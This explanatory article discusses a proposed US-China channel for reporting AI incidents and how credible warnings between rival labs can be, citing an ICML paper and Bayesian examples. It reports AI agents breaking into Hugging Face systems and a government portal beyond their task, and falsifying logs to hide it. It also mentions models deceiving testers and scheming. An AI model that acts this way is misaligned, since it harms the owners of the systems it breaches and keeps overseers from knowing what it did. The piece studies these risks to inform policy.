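The dialogue has begun, in that officials held talks in September and the presidents discussed AI in November. The incident channel seems less advanced. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* described the two leaders as trying to bring the idea "closer to fruition", and a promise of more cooperation does not show that the channel has opened since. The September announcements do not define an incident or name the offices that would send and receive notices. The understanding on military AI rests on what one American official said on television. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

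Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said at a panel discussion that the limited September results might be close to the most that relations now allow. He thinks China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

### When an accident looks like an attack

An AI agent is a program in which a model carries out a task by acting on a computer or online, often with little supervision. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face during a safety exercise. According to VOA, they tried to conceal this by falsifying logs, the records of a computer's activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data.

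Hugging Face is an American company and Australia is an American ally, so neither had much reason to suspect an attack by Washington. A Chinese ministry that found the same traces in its network would see an intrusion by an American system and a deliberate effort to hide it. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 15 November that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Xiao adds that officials would have less time to work out what had happened because AI systems act so fast.

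The July incident also makes concealment a less reliable sign of human intent than it used to be. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government initially thinks an intrusion is as likely to be an attack as an accident, and then finds falsified logs. If 80 per cent of attackers falsify logs and only 5 per cent of accidents involve anything similar, the probability of an attack is 94 per cent by Bayes's rule. If agents that go astray instead falsify logs 40 per cent of the time, the probability is 67 per cent.

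A notice that an intrusion was an accident is convincing only if it contains information that an attacker would be reluctant to give away, because an attacker would also claim it was an accident. The notice could list the times of the intrusion and the network addresses involved, for the recipient to compare with its own records. It could also identify the model, its operator and its assigned task. It should include whether the agent is still running, how to block it, and the name of a technical expert who can answer questions at once. Since an agent may have falsified its own logs, the sender should also include records that the agent could not alter, such as those of the company whose network it used.

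An attacker that sent a notice like this would lose its access to the target, especially if the notice arrived before the target had noticed anything. Suppose a government responsible for an accident would send one 80 per cent of the time and an attacker only 10 per cent of the time. A recipient who had put the probability of an attack at 67 per cent would lower it to 20 per cent after receiving a notice.

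A government may not know enough to write such a message in time. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 on the Hugging Face incident dates the attack to 11–13 July, and the company found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Until then, Washington could not truthfully have told anyone whose agents were responsible. Governments may therefore need to send a short first message saying that they are investigating, then send the evidence when they have it.

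Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules that make their own companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before they tell each other about it, and appoint technical staff to communicate. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thinks the leaders of both countries should quickly learn of an incident affecting the command of nuclear weapons.

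A high threshold for reporting would spare both governments many minor reports, but even an intrusion that does no physical damage can alarm the victim. For example, an agent reading files in a defence ministry might look like preparation for war. The threshold should probably depend partly on whose system the agent has entered.

Notices also involve the trade-off between transparency and security. A full account of how an agent got in would describe a weakness that the recipient's hackers could use elsewhere, and might reveal what an unreleased American model can do. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The two governments could agree in advance on a standard form that leaves out the method of entry, and practise using it. Xiao proposes joint or parallel exercises on system failures and misinterpretation, which would give officials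 some experience before a real incident.

### Warnings that a rival does not believe

Besides sending notices of past incidents, a government or company might want to warn a rival that an AI system is about to become dangerous. The rival might suspect a trick to slow its own work. CIA staff suspected a similar trick in 1956, when a Soviet scientist said that his country's satellite might be late. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators claimed in 2026 that Washington had asked for talks on AI because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand.

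*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), analyses this problem for two competing laboratories. Each has a private system that warns it early of danger, and decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

The paper calls its first result a hysteresis trap, after the tendency of a system to stay as it is when conditions have changed. Each laboratory fears falling behind in the race, so it demands such strong evidence of danger before acting that even a compelling warning fails to bring about joint safety work. The second result is that a laboratory can destroy its rival's trust in anything it shares if it discloses evidence selectively to make a danger look worse.

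A simpler calculation shows how suspicion weakens a true warning. Let p be the probability that the rival gave to the danger beforehand, and r the chance that the other side would issue the same warning if there were no danger. Assume that it always issues the warning if the danger is real. After hearing it, the rival should put the probability of danger at

p/(p + (1 − p)r).

Suppose a laboratory warns a rival of a danger that the rival considers 20 per cent likely (p), and the rival sees a 50 per cent chance that it would receive the warning even if there were no danger (r). The warning raises the probability only to 33 per cent. If the rival can repeat the laboratory's test on its own models, and a false warning would pass this check one time in ten, a warning that passes raises the probability to 83 per cent. A rival that would fund a safety project only if the danger was more likely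 than not would ignore the unchecked warning and act on the checked one.

The ICML paper likewise finds that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence for itself. Laboratories that use similar methods are best able to do this. A company that finds its model deceiving its testers could share the test, and a rival with a comparable model could run it within days. A laboratory that is far behind, or on a very different technical path, may have no model that shows the problem. It would then have to trust a warning from the competitor that would gain the most from its slowing down. The rivals best able to check a warning also tend to be close together in the race, where they have the most to lose by pausing.

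A rival has good reason to discount warnings that a laboratory discloses selectively, such as the only two alarming results from ten tests. The laboratory can address this by announcing its tests beforehand and publishing every result, much as CAISI committed to a set of benchmarks before testing DeepSeek's model. The ICML paper also examines whether laboratories could manipulate current warning systems to their own advantage. It offers a simplified way to score warnings, based on a published safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) about scheming, in which an AI pursues its own aims while hiding them from the people in charge. If two laboratories agreed on such a scoring method before either had anything to report, neither could easily change the standard afterwards to exaggerate its own warning or play down the other's.
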